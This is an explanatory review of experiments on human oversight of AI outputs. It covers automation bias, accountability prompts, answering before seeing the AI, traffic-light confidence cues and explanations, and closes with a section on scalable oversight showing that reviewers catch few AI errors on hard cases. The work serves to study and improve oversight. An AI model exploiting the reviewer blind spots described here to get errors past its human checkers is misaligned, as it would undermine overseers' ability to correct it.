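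The main measure is *synergy*, the performance of the human and AI together minus that of whichever did better alone. This is a demanding standard. If referees alone get 80 per cent of rulings right, the AI alone gets 90 per cent and the two together get 87 per cent, synergy is negative even though the combination beats the referees.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (negative synergy). The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better. In the second case, the agency would have made fewer errors by leaving the AI's outputs alone. The residual error formula predicts this result for an accurate system with a reviewer who introduces errors into too many correct drafts.

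As a simple first test, an agency can ask referees to decide a sample of appeals without seeing the AI's drafts, then compare their accuracy with that of the drafts. If the drafts are clearly more accurate, the agency should not assume that an ordinary review will improve them. The average result does not prove that review cannot help, because the experiments varied greatly and most gave people no chance to improve.

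Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) examined this last point in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* by reanalysing the collection, which they count as 74 studies. The typical study was a single session with no practice and a median of 30 cases. Only ten of the 74 included outcome feedback, which tells people whether they were right. The table gives their estimates of synergy as *Hedges' g*, a measure similar to Cohen's d. A value above zero means that the human and AI together did better than the better of the two alone.

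| Studies | No outcome feedback (95% credible interval) | Outcome feedback (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Those in which the AI explained its answers | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Feedback might help people learn when an AI's explanation is a sign of a good answer and when it merely sounds convincing, but there is still little evidence for this. Only 24 of the 370 results involve people who had both explanations and feedback, and the interval for those results includes zero. No study in the collection randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so studies with feedback may have differed from the others in other ways. Berger, Burton and colleagues acknowledge that randomized experiments are needed before anyone can draw causal conclusions.

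Even if feedback works, it may be hard to provide outside the laboratory. Experimenters can show the correct answer after each case because they already know it. A referee might learn months later that a higher authority overturned a ruling, and would never hear about wrong rulings that nobody appealed.

A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies is consistent with the findings of Vaccaro and colleagues. It found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). The article reports on an essay in the medical journal JAMA that uses this review and the 2024 meta-analysis to argue that a physician who checks a superior AI is likely to make its results worse. One of the essay's four authors runs an AI health company and another invests in AI businesses. They acknowledge that most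 of their evidence comes from simulated cases.

Trials in real clinics can look much more favourable because they compare people using AI with people working alone. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported mammogram screening or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method, and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent. In another trial, of 685 patients, doctors performing colonoscopies found a type of growth that can become cancerous in 54.8 per cent of patients with computer assistance and 40.4 per cent without it.

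These substantial benefits do not contradict the meta-analysis. Neither trial had a group in which the AI decided alone, so neither shows what the doctors contributed to the accuracy of the decisions. A hospital deciding whether to adopt the AI needs a comparison with people working alone, but it needs a comparison with the AI alone to find out whether reviewers catch the AI's errors.

### From the laboratory to the office

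Random assignment makes laboratory experiments good at showing what causes a change. When teachers treat the same grade differently under a different label, the label must be responsible. The levels that the experiments measure are much less likely to hold elsewhere, and one reason is the number of errors:

| Experiment | AI outputs that were wrong | Outputs per person |
|---|---|---|
| Goulas and colleagues | 1 in 1 | 1 |
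| Beck and colleagues, scored tables | 4 in 7 | 7 |
| Qazi and colleagues, flawed-advice group | 3 in 6 | 6 |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 in 40 | 40 |

Researchers plant this many errors because they would otherwise need thousands of participants to observe enough misses. But few organisations would keep using a system that was wrong half the time. In visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. If this effect also applies to AI outputs, people catch a larger share of errors in these experiments than they would at work, and also reject more correct outputs. Goulas and colleagues could not measure how often teachers overrode correct grades, because they showed teachers only incorrect grades.

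The participants also had little to lose. Goulas and colleagues gave €0.50 to charity for each completed survey, and the patients in Qazi and colleagues' cases were fictitious. A reviewer whose mistake could deprive a family of its income has more reason to be careful. But motivation may not make up for the rarity of errors, since radiologists missed more of the added cancers in routine screening than in the laboratory.

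Short sessions could bias the results in either direction. Judging by average times, Beck and colleagues' participants finished their ten tables in about nine minutes, which the researchers note may have been too short for fatigue to show. Nobody in these experiments worked with the same system for months, long enough to get comfortable with it, as the Nevada lawmaker imagined, or to learn where it tends to fail.

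Finally, most experiments ask people to repeat the AI's task with the same material the AI had. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that this can mislead research on clinical AI, because measures such as trust, reliance and accuracy on the AI's task often don't show when a system is useful to clinicians. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study were more accurate when they had the patient's history, and a referee who conducted the hearing also knows things that are not in the draft. An experiment that withholds this knowledge may underestimate what a reviewer can contribute.

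Some evidence suggests that professionals copy AI text less in practice than laboratory results imply. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, tested whether a classifier could distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. The classifier did little better than chance, and the two groups' notes did not differ significantly in the diagnoses, tests or treatments they recorded. The physicians evidently did not paste in the chatbot's assessments on any large scale. Their notes cannot be used to determine how many of the chatbot's errors they noticed.

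## Experiments on holding the reviewer responsible

An accountability prompt tells reviewers that they will answer for their decision. It is easy to add and seems to address *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of people who share a task to feel less responsible for it. A reviewer may, for example, assume that the AI has already done the checking. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings warns that accountability could erode if computer systems weaken their users' sense of moral agency.

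*Check the box!* (Kupfer et al., 2023) distinguishes responsibility, the duty to complete a task, from accountability, the obligation to explain and justify a decision. Accountability prompts often appeal to both.

### When accountability improves thinking

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when accountability reduces bias, leaves it unchanged or makes it worse. In their account, accountability helps most when people learn, before making a decision, that they will have to justify themselves, and when they do not know what their audience thinks. It also helps if the audience cares about how people reach the decision, not only how it turns out.

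An earlier experiment tested the first two of these conditions. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their views on four political issues, including the death penalty. Some participants expected their answers to stay anonymous. Others expected to justify their views to another participant in a recorded conversation, and some of them were told in advance whether that person was liberal or conservative. Participants wrote down their thoughts either before or after they took a position.

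People who knew their audience's views moved their own closer to them. Those who did not know the audience's views thought in more complex ways and considered possible objections, provided they had not yet taken a position. Once people had taken a position, being accountable made them concentrate on defending it.

A referee whose manager plainly wants drafts approved can satisfy the manager by approving them. If the agency asks for reasons only after sign-off, the referee will probably look for ways to justify the ruling. The referee is more likely to look for mistakes if they know, before reading the draft, that they will have to explain their decision to an auditor whose opinion they cannot guess.

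Tetlock and colleagues scored how complex people's thoughts were on questions that had no correct answer, so they could not test whether accountable people were right more often.

The third condition concerns what the reviewer has to justify. Under *outcome accountability*, the agency might judge referees by how many of their rulings survive a further appeal. Under *process accountability*, it might ask which parts of the transcript they had compared with the draft. Kupfer and colleagues cite two studies from the 1990s in which holding people responsible for the process improved their performance, but holding them responsible for the outcome did not. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews the experiments that favour process accountability but also notes blind spots in that research. One risk is that people follow the procedure without doing what it is for, as many nurses do when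 a colleague tells them the dose before they double-check it.

Accountability can also make decisions worse. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies simulated a meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, even if it was not the most accurate. Hall (2015) cites studies that link accountability to more age stereotyping, wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations.

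### Students and pilots

Much of the early research on automation bias used simulated flights. In one experiment, which Skitka reported to NASA in *Automation*, 80 students had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but that the other instruments were always accurate.

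The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 among students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although accurate instruments on the same screen contradicted them. Overall, the aid raised the average number of correct responses from 83.7 to 88.7.

In a study published in 2000, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested the effect of accountability, also with students and simulated flights. Students who had to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance made fewer automation-related errors and, according to Kupfer and colleagues, checked the automation's recommendations more. More checking should help in a task like this, where reading a gauge is enough to reveal the mistake, but it may help less with a draft ruling if the referee has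 to know the law to recognise the error.

The result did not carry over to professional pilots. In a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had "glass cockpit" pilots, who fly with electronic displays, complete simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Perhaps pilots already feel responsible for a flight, so an experimenter's instruction adds little. Kupfer and colleagues report a related point from Skitka's team, that people in experiments expect to be evaluated anyway, so even those in the control group may feel accountable.

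When Mosier and colleagues looked at the data again, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance did better than the others. The researchers did not assign this feeling at random, so it may not have caused the better performance. Suppose careful pilots miss one problem in ten and say they feel accountable, while less careful pilots miss three in ten and do not. Feeling accountable would then be strongly linked to catching errors, even if persuading the less careful pilots to feel accountable would not make them more careful. Pilots who had just checked everything might also have reported feeling accountable because they had done so. The researchers also chose this comparison after the main one had failed, which gave them more chances to find a difference by luck.

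*The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also reports results for people who perceived themselves as accountable. The same objection applies to any comparison based on that perception.

In another simulated-flight study that Kupfer and colleagues describe, two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. However, participants who had learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system did better than those who only saw a prompt to verify it. Teaching reviewers about the mistakes they are likely to make may be more useful than reminding them to check.

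### A legal notice on a hiring dashboard

Kupfer and colleagues tested whether an accountability prompt based on the GDPR would make people check an AI's assessments of job applicants. Their 93 participants, 90 per cent of them full-time students, used a dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. In each task, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one. Participants had to open an applicant's profile to discover such an error, and had at most ten minutes per task.

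One group received only basic instructions. A second group also read that similar systems had made errors and that they should check all the relevant information. A third group read that Article 22 of the GDPR obliged them to verify the dashboard's assessment, and their instructions included the sentence "You are responsible for the selection decision." The researchers also told this group that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

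| Average | Basic instructions | Warning about errors | Notice of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked because they felt responsible (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.70 | 3.50 |
| Detailed pages opened, first task | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, first task | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, second task | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The notice raised people's scores for feeling responsible, but it did not significantly increase checking or improve their choices. The effect on feeling responsible is doubtful, since the survey asked people whether they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible "due to the GDPR", which the other two groups' instructions had not mentioned.

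The warning about errors led people to open more of the detailed pages in the first task, but they did not choose significantly better applicants. They still rated their own decisions more highly than the group with basic instructions did. An agency that judged a warning by its reviewers' opinions might therefore conclude that it had worked.

Across all participants, those who opened more of the detailed pages chose better applicants, with correlations of 0.49 in the first task and 0.34 in the second. As with the pilots, this link does not show that getting people to check more would improve their decisions by the same amount, because diligent participants may have been better at the task anyway.

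Kupfer and colleagues suggest that the notice may have failed because it made people responsible for the outcome and not the process. This explanation is only partly convincing, because the notice also told people they would have to explain their reasoning. The experiment left little room for improvement, since every group chose more than four of the five suitable applicants on average. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could also easily have missed a modest benefit. The published averages and spreads are compatible with the notice having raised the average by up to about 0.4 applicants in the first task.

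### Advice that fits a stereotype

A prompt that does little to raise the overall catch rate could still make review fairer. In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat study *selective adherence*, where people follow an algorithm more readily when its advice matches a stereotype they already hold. They had found this pattern in an earlier survey experiment with Dutch participants.

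Suppose a Nevada referee believes that young claimants rarely look for work. The referee might approve a draft that wrongly denies benefits to a young claimant, but catch the same mistake in an older claimant's case. If both groups had the same number of wrong drafts, an overall catch rate of 60 per cent could then be the average of 80 per cent for older claimants and 40 per cent for younger ones.

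Busuioc and Alon-Barkat planned a follow-up that would repeat the experiment but tell a random group in advance that they would be accountable for their decisions. Their conference abstract gives the design but no result, so it is not evidence that accountability reduces this bias. In theory, accountability could reduce the bias if people expected to justify themselves to someone whose views they did not know, but it could strengthen the bias if they expected their audience to share the stereotype.

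### A prompt when doctor and AI disagree

The experiments described so far mostly compared people who received an accountability message with people who did not. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, compared several ways of assigning responsibility. Between December 2025 and January 2026, they recruited 105 licensed physicians through a Chinese online platform and assigned them to four groups. They excluded nine who failed attention checks, leaving 24 in each group.

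Each physician diagnosed ten written cases adapted from the national medical licensing examination. Two experts had classified five as easy and five as difficult. For each case, the physician recorded a diagnosis and their confidence in it, and then saw a diagnosis and explanation from the language model GPT-5.2. The physician could revise the first diagnosis if the two disagreed, and otherwise moved on to the next case.

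The control group received no statement about responsibility. The other three groups read a statement at the start that said how accountability was divided between physicians and the AI's developers. Physicians were fully accountable in the *full responsibility* group and shared accountability with the developers in the *equal responsibility* group. In the *dynamic responsibility* group, a prompt reminded physicians of their accountability when they disagreed with the AI.

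Liu and Wu measured how many final diagnoses were correct. They also measured *calibration*, the gap between physicians' confidence and their accuracy, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A smaller gap is better.

| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Difference from control (95% confidence interval) | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.4 points (−8.9 to 9.8) | 0.193 |
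| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | −9.6 points (−19.9 to 0.7) | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 12.5 points (4.3 to 20.7) | 0.040 |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made almost no difference to their average accuracy, though the confidence interval includes both a useful benefit and a harmful effect. The result also cannot show what real liability does, since nobody could sue these physicians over a fictitious patient. Most doctors presumably think they are responsible for their diagnoses even without being told.

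Equal responsibility significantly worsened calibration. It may also have reduced accuracy, but the evidence is inconclusive. Liu and Wu suggest diffusion of responsibility as an explanation, but they did not measure how responsible the physicians felt. An agency should at least be wary of telling its referees that the AI's developer shares responsibility for the ruling.

The prompt was more promising. Physicians who saw it got about one more case in ten right than the control group. Everyone had recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer, and the accuracy of these first diagnoses did not differ significantly among the four groups. The benefit therefore seems to have arisen after physicians saw the AI's answer, and it came on top of any benefit from having them commit to a diagnosis first.

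The number of revisions does not explain the result. Physicians in the equal and dynamic groups revised more often than those in the other two groups, and the equal and dynamic groups did not differ significantly in how often they revised. Yet one of them finished with 49.6 per cent correct and the other with 71.7 per cent. Suppose two physicians start with six of ten cases right and each change two diagnoses. One corrects two mistakes and finishes with eight right, while the other abandons two correct diagnoses and finishes with four. The prompt may have helped physicians recognise when the AI was right, which would be an increase in sensitivity in signal detection theory.

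Confirming this would require knowing how often GPT-5.2 was right, which Liu and Wu do not report. They also do not separate physicians' responses to correct advice from their responses to wrong advice, so readers cannot calculate a catch rate or a false override rate. If most of the AI's diagnoses were correct, a prompt that improved accuracy might have reduced under-reliance without helping physicians catch more of the AI's errors.

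The effect is also large enough to warrant caution. Its Cohen's d is about 0.9, far above the corrected averages for nudges in other fields. With 24 people per group, a trial like this can reliably detect only differences of about 13 percentage points or more, so if the true effect is smaller, a significant result is likely to exaggerate it. A new trial would need about 160 physicians per group to reliably detect a gain of 5 points.

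The dynamic group's calibration gap of 0.04 is puzzling. Liu and Wu define the gap as the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy, and they code each diagnosis as right or wrong. If they calculated the gap case by case, physicians in this group had almost complete confidence in their correct diagnoses and almost none in their wrong ones. That is hard to believe, given that they got 28 per cent of the cases wrong. Averaging each physician's confidence and accuracy before comparing them could produce a lower figure, because overconfidence in some cases would cancel out underconfidence in others.

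The equal group sizes are also surprising. The paper describes simple randomisation, which would divide 96 people into four groups of exactly 24 only about once in 900 trials. A recruitment quota on the platform could explain the equal sizes.

The physicians inevitably knew which statement and prompts they had received, because those messages were the treatment. Liu and Wu tried to limit bias by using an analyst who did not know which group was which, but some physicians may still have revised their diagnoses because they guessed what the researchers wanted. The three groups with a responsibility statement also saw different prompts before finalising a diagnosis, so the trial cannot separate the effect of a prompt's timing from the effect of its wording.

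Even if a larger trial confirms the benefit, a prompt triggered by disagreement cannot help when the reviewer and the AI make the same mistake. Suppose the AI gets 50 of 1,000 appeals wrong, and the referee independently reaches the same wrong conclusion in 20 of those 50. No prompt would appear in those 20 cases, so the rulings would be wrong even if the referee responded perfectly to every prompt.

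The prompt also requires the reviewer's own first answer to compare with the AI's. Nevada's referees would have to reach their own ruling before seeing the draft, which would use up much of the time the tool was meant to save. Liu and Wu also note that the prompt could lose its effect as people get used to it, and ten cases in one online session are too few to test that.

### What the reviewer can answer for

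An accountability prompt assumes that the reviewer has a real influence on the result. Douer and Meyer (2022), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, studied how people judge that influence. In each pair of participants, one made decisions with help from an automated system while the other watched. The experiment used two systems with different capabilities.

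The two participants broadly agreed on how responsible the decision-maker was. But decision-makers tended to blame bad outcomes on the system more than on their own limitations, while observers gave too little weight to how capable the system was. Douer and Meyer warn that managers may therefore overestimate the user's contribution and hold users responsible for bad outcomes when those users were right to trust the system.

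Suppose an AI gets 99 per cent of rulings right and a referee working alone gets 90 per cent right. If the referee cannot tell which of the AI's drafts are wrong, they will make the fewest mistakes by approving all of them. About one in 100 of the rulings they sign will then be wrong. A manager who looks only at that ruling will see that the referee approved a mistake, even though any other policy would have led to more mistakes overall.

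Referees who expect such blame could protect themselves by changing more drafts. Douer and Meyer expect that users who rightly feel they contribute little may interfere more than necessary and worsen the overall results. Pressure to show that they are doing something could add to this. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, give another reason to expect under-reliance. They argue that people analyse information more critically when accountability is high, so they notice an adviser's imperfections more readily.

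Accountability may also make referees defer too much to the AI. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) describes a worry among ethicists that officials will rely too much on an algorithm because they fear punishment for departing from its advice. A referee who overrules a correct draft has to explain the mistake alone, whereas one who approves a wrong draft can point to the AI. Accountability may therefore lead to too many overrides or too few, depending on which mistake the referee expects the agency to punish.

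Douer and Meyer recommend showing users and outside observers how well the person and the system perform, and how much the person contributes to the outcome. In Nevada, such figures might show that referees catch most wrong dates but hardly any missing testimony. The agency could then reasonably hold referees accountable for checking dates, but it would need another way to catch omissions.

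## Experiments on how the AI's output is presented

Besides telling referees that they will answer for a ruling, an agency can decide when the AI's draft appears, what information comes with it and how referees check it. Researchers have tested several such changes. Some of their experiments report results separately for wrong and correct outputs, which shows what a change makes worse as well as what it improves.

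### Thinking before the answer appears

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine. To interrupt quick judgments, a hospital might make doctors pause before they settle on a diagnosis, or ask them to rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They suspected that people follow an AI based on a general impression of how good it is, and rarely weigh each recommendation on its merits.

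The 199 participants, recruited through the crowdworking site Mechanical Turk, looked at photographs of meals. They had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with one that tasted similar but contained fewer. A simulated AI named the ingredient and suggested four replacements, each with its estimated carbohydrate saving and similarity of flavour. In a quarter of the scored questions, it wrongly named a low-carbohydrate ingredient.

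Under the ordinary designs, participants saw the advice and explanation at once. Under the cognitive forcing designs, they had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click a button to request it. For comparison, some participants worked without AI. The table shows how well people did at finding the right ingredient:

| | No AI | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
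| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points and more than tripled the share of correct answers on the questions the AI got wrong. But people without AI got 49 per cent of those questions right, so cognitive forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's bad advice.

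Rejecting a wrong suggestion was also easier than correcting it. People under cognitive forcing rejected 52 of every 100 wrong suggestions but found the correct ingredient for only 27. A referee might similarly sense that a draft ruling is wrong but replace it with a different wrong ruling.

Across all questions combined, cognitive forcing made no significant difference, which suggests that it led to fewer correct answers when the AI was right. The published averages imply that, on questions where the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72 per cent of the time when they saw the advice at once and about 67 per cent under cognitive forcing. On these figures, cognitive forcing would produce more correct answers overall only if the AI was wrong more than about one time in five. That threshold is very rough because it depends on a small difference between rounded averages. Still,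 an agency whose system gets 5 per cent of drafts wrong could use cognitive forcing to catch more of those errors and yet issue more wrong rulings overall.

Participants rated the cognitive forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, though these two differences were not significant. Across the designs with AI, people who rated trust and liking higher tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. An agency that has its referees vote for their favourite screen could therefore choose one with which they miss more errors.

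The benefit also depended on how much a person enjoys mental effort, which Buçinca and colleagues measured as *need for cognition*. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing helped both high and low scorers find the right ingredient. On the harder task of also choosing the best replacement, only high scorers improved significantly, from 2 to 11 per cent.

The three cognitive forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives an agency no reason to prefer making referees write their own ruling first over imposing a short delay. But each session lasted only about 15 minutes, and referees who face the same delay with every draft may learn to spend it on something else.

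### Heart sounds and a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether giving an answer before seeing the AI's helps people notice that the AI has stopped working properly. In the study, 18 final-year medical students and 30 physicians classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half of the participants saw the AI's classification before they heard each sound. The others classified the sound themselves, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

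The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate when its developers validated it. They then made it steadily worse. It was right on 90 per cent of the first ten sounds, 60 per cent of the next ten, 50 per cent of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

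Participants' average accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. Because the AI was always wrong in the last block, every correct answer there meant rejecting its advice. Participants who saw the AI's answer first rejected it for 65 per cent of the sounds, while those who gave their own answer first did so for only 52 per cent, which is about chance.

The published averages and spreads imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −2 to 27 points for this difference. This is weak evidence that answering first does harm, but it makes a large benefit in that block unlikely.

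The group's initial answers, recorded before people saw the AI's advice, did not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks. In the last block, however, its final answers were at least 6 points less accurate than its initial ones. Some participants had classified the sound correctly and then changed their answer to match the AI's. This helps to explain the failure. Cognitive forcing had produced an independent judgment, as intended, but participants could then replace it with the AI's wrong answer.

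Participants had good reason to change their answers, given what they believed about the AI. Suppose a physician is right 75 per cent of the time, an AI is right 96 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree about whether a sound is normal, the AI is right in about 89 per cent of cases. The physician should usually defer to the AI, unless they have a reason to think the 96 per cent figure no longer applies.

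Only six of the 48 participants reported afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes. In the group that answered first, people became less confident in their first answers as the session went on, although those answers did not get worse. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants questioned their own judgment when they should have questioned the AI.

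This may be why answering first failed here, while cognitive forcing helped with the meals. Someone who looks carefully at a photograph can see the bread that the AI missed, but a heart sound is harder to judge, and hearing it again may not settle the matter. If so, having referees record their own findings first could help them catch a wrong date, which they can confirm in the transcript. It would help them less in judging whether a witness was credible, where they might defer to the draft.

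The two experiments differ in other ways. The heart sounds always came in the same order of declining reliability, so tiredness could have contributed to the fall in accuracy. The mismatched picture makes it impossible to tell how much of the last block's result came from the AI's wrong answers alone.

An organisation might have reasons other than catching errors for asking people to answer before they see the AI's output. Schlicker and colleagues note that the practice could help physicians keep their diagnostic skills. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* reports that people's aversion to AI support for diagnosis disappeared in hypothetical scenarios where the physician formed an opinion before looking at the AI's output. Patients might then trust a procedure that does not protect them from the AI's mistakes.

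### Accuracy ratings and traffic lights

The heart-sound participants had one accuracy figure for the whole session, and that figure was wrong for most of the session. A cue that varied from case to case could direct a reviewer's attention to the outputs most likely to contain errors.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a cue on 72 physicians with training in AI. Each physician assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendation for each. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. Unlike in the team's earlier trial, both groups received the same mixture of sound and flawed advice, and only one group saw the cue.

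The cue gave physicians ChatGPT's overall accuracy on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, so that they would start with realistic expectations. For each case, it also showed a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, which the researchers derived from the average of three language models from different families.

Physicians who saw the cue scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. The interval includes effects ranging from too small to matter much to very large.

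The score covers all six cases. If the whole benefit came from the three flawed ones, the gain on those would be about 15 points. But some of it may have come from physicians who saw a favourable rating and accepted sound advice they would otherwise have doubted. An agency that wants to catch errors would want to know how much of the benefit came from each.

The trial also enrolled more than the 50 participants that Lahore University of Management Sciences had planned in its registry entry. Enlarging a trial is harmless if the researchers decide to do it without looking at the results, but it can produce false positives if they add people until a difference becomes significant. The p-value was 0.016, so another team should repeat the trial before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

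#### The nudge and the information

Qazi and colleagues call the whole cue a behavioural nudge, but part of it did more than change how the physicians' choice was presented. The colours and the general statement changed the presentation, while the rating behind the colours added new information, because three other models contributed to an assessment of the advice. That assessment would probably have helped the physicians however it was presented.

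A good rating shows which outputs are more likely to be wrong, unlike a warning that looks the same in every case. The corrected average effect of nudges in other fields is close to zero, so a 7.6-point gain more plausibly comes from better information than from presentation alone.

A trial with more groups could separate the effect of the rating from the effect of the traffic-light display. One group would see only the general accuracy statement, another would read the three models' rating in an ordinary sentence, and a third would see the full traffic light. If the sentence worked as well as the light, an agency would do better to spend its money on improving the rating than on designing the screen.

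#### When the light is wrong

The traffic light can protect reviewers only against errors that the other models detect. In this trial, the researchers deliberately inserted the errors into the advice. Other language models are less likely to share these errors than ones ChatGPT makes unaided, because language models learn from similar text. The light may therefore have been more reliable in the trial than it would be in practice.

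An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose Nevada's system produces 50 wrong drafts, and the referees catch 60 per cent of them without a light. With the light, they catch 80 per cent of the wrong drafts marked red but only 30 per cent of those marked green, because a green light reassures them:

| Wrong drafts marked red | Wrong drafts marked green | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
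| 45 | 5 | 37.5 (75%) |
| 20 | 30 | 25 (50%) |

In the second row, the other models make most of the same mistakes as the system, and the referees do worse with the light than without it. A trial that used only errors inserted by hand could miss this danger.

Showing people the AI's own confidence may help even less. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, some participants saw a message with the AI's confidence in its suggestion whenever that confidence was low. They did no better than those who saw only the explanation, though the experiment was not designed to compare different sources of confidence ratings.

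### Explanations

An explanation is supposed to let a reviewer follow the AI's reasoning and find any faulty step. This can work if checking the explanation takes less effort than deciding the case from scratch, for example because it links each finding to the relevant line of the transcript. An explanation that only gives a fluent argument for the conclusion does not make errors easier to find, and it may leave the reviewer thinking there is no need to look for them.

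Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people treated explanations as a general sign of competence without examining their content. In their own experiment, every group with AI received an explanation, so it cannot show whether explanations reduced or increased over-reliance.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment on how a language model's explanations affect laypeople's accuracy in medical diagnosis. According to Xu, one of the researchers, the explanations improved accuracy by about 13 per cent when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21 per cent when it was wrong. If both figures use the same baseline, explanations would improve average accuracy as long as the AI was wrong less than 38 per cent of the time. Average accuracy could therefore rise while people caught fewer of the AI's errors.

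Physicians in that experiment maintained their accuracy even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale. In Qazi's earlier trial, flawed advice from ChatGPT clearly lowered the scores of physicians with 20 hours of AI training. Expertise may protect people from errors that conflict with what they know well but not from subtler ones, though we can't tell from these two experiments because they used different tasks.

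The form of an explanation can matter among specialists too. Spitzer and colleagues compared formats for a language model's explanations to radiologists. According to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a report on their experiment, step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnostic performance and more appropriate reliance on the advice. Radiologists were more likely to follow incorrect suggestions when the model instead presented a differential diagnosis, a list doctors routinely use of conditions that could account for the findings.

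One possible reason is that each step gives the reader something to compare with the image, while a list can make its first entry look as if it was chosen after a fair comparison with the others. A draft ruling that goes through the legal requirements one at a time might have the same advantage over one that lists several possible grounds for refusing benefits. The advantage may not carry over, though, because radiologists can look at the image themselves, while referees may have to search an hour of testimony.

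### Checking answers you could not have given

Referees usually know the law they apply, but in other jobs the AI may know more than its reviewer. Researchers in *scalable oversight* look for procedures that let a less capable judge, such as a non-specialist, check the work of a more capable AI.

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who discussed difficult questions with a language model gave more correct answers than either the people or the model did alone. The participants described cross-examining the model and asking it for specific information, and the researchers suggested that these strategies had helped.

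Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, offer a less encouraging explanation. They went back to the conversations about factual questions and counted the messages people had sent. People who reached the correct answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who reached a wrong one. Participants did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

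With this strategy, a person and a model together can outscore either one alone, even if the person has no skill at judging AI answers. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions with four options each and guesses the other 60. Alone, they get about 55 right. The model gets 75 right and is equally accurate on the questions the person knows and the ones they don't. If the person answers the 40 they know and copies the model for the rest, the team gets 85.

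But the person catches the model's mistakes only among the 40 questions they could answer without help. If the questions are so hard that the person knows only five answers, the team gets about 76 right, hardly more than the model alone. An organisation that tested its reviewers on easy cases could conclude that they are good overseers and then rely on them for hard cases, where they would catch almost no mistakes.

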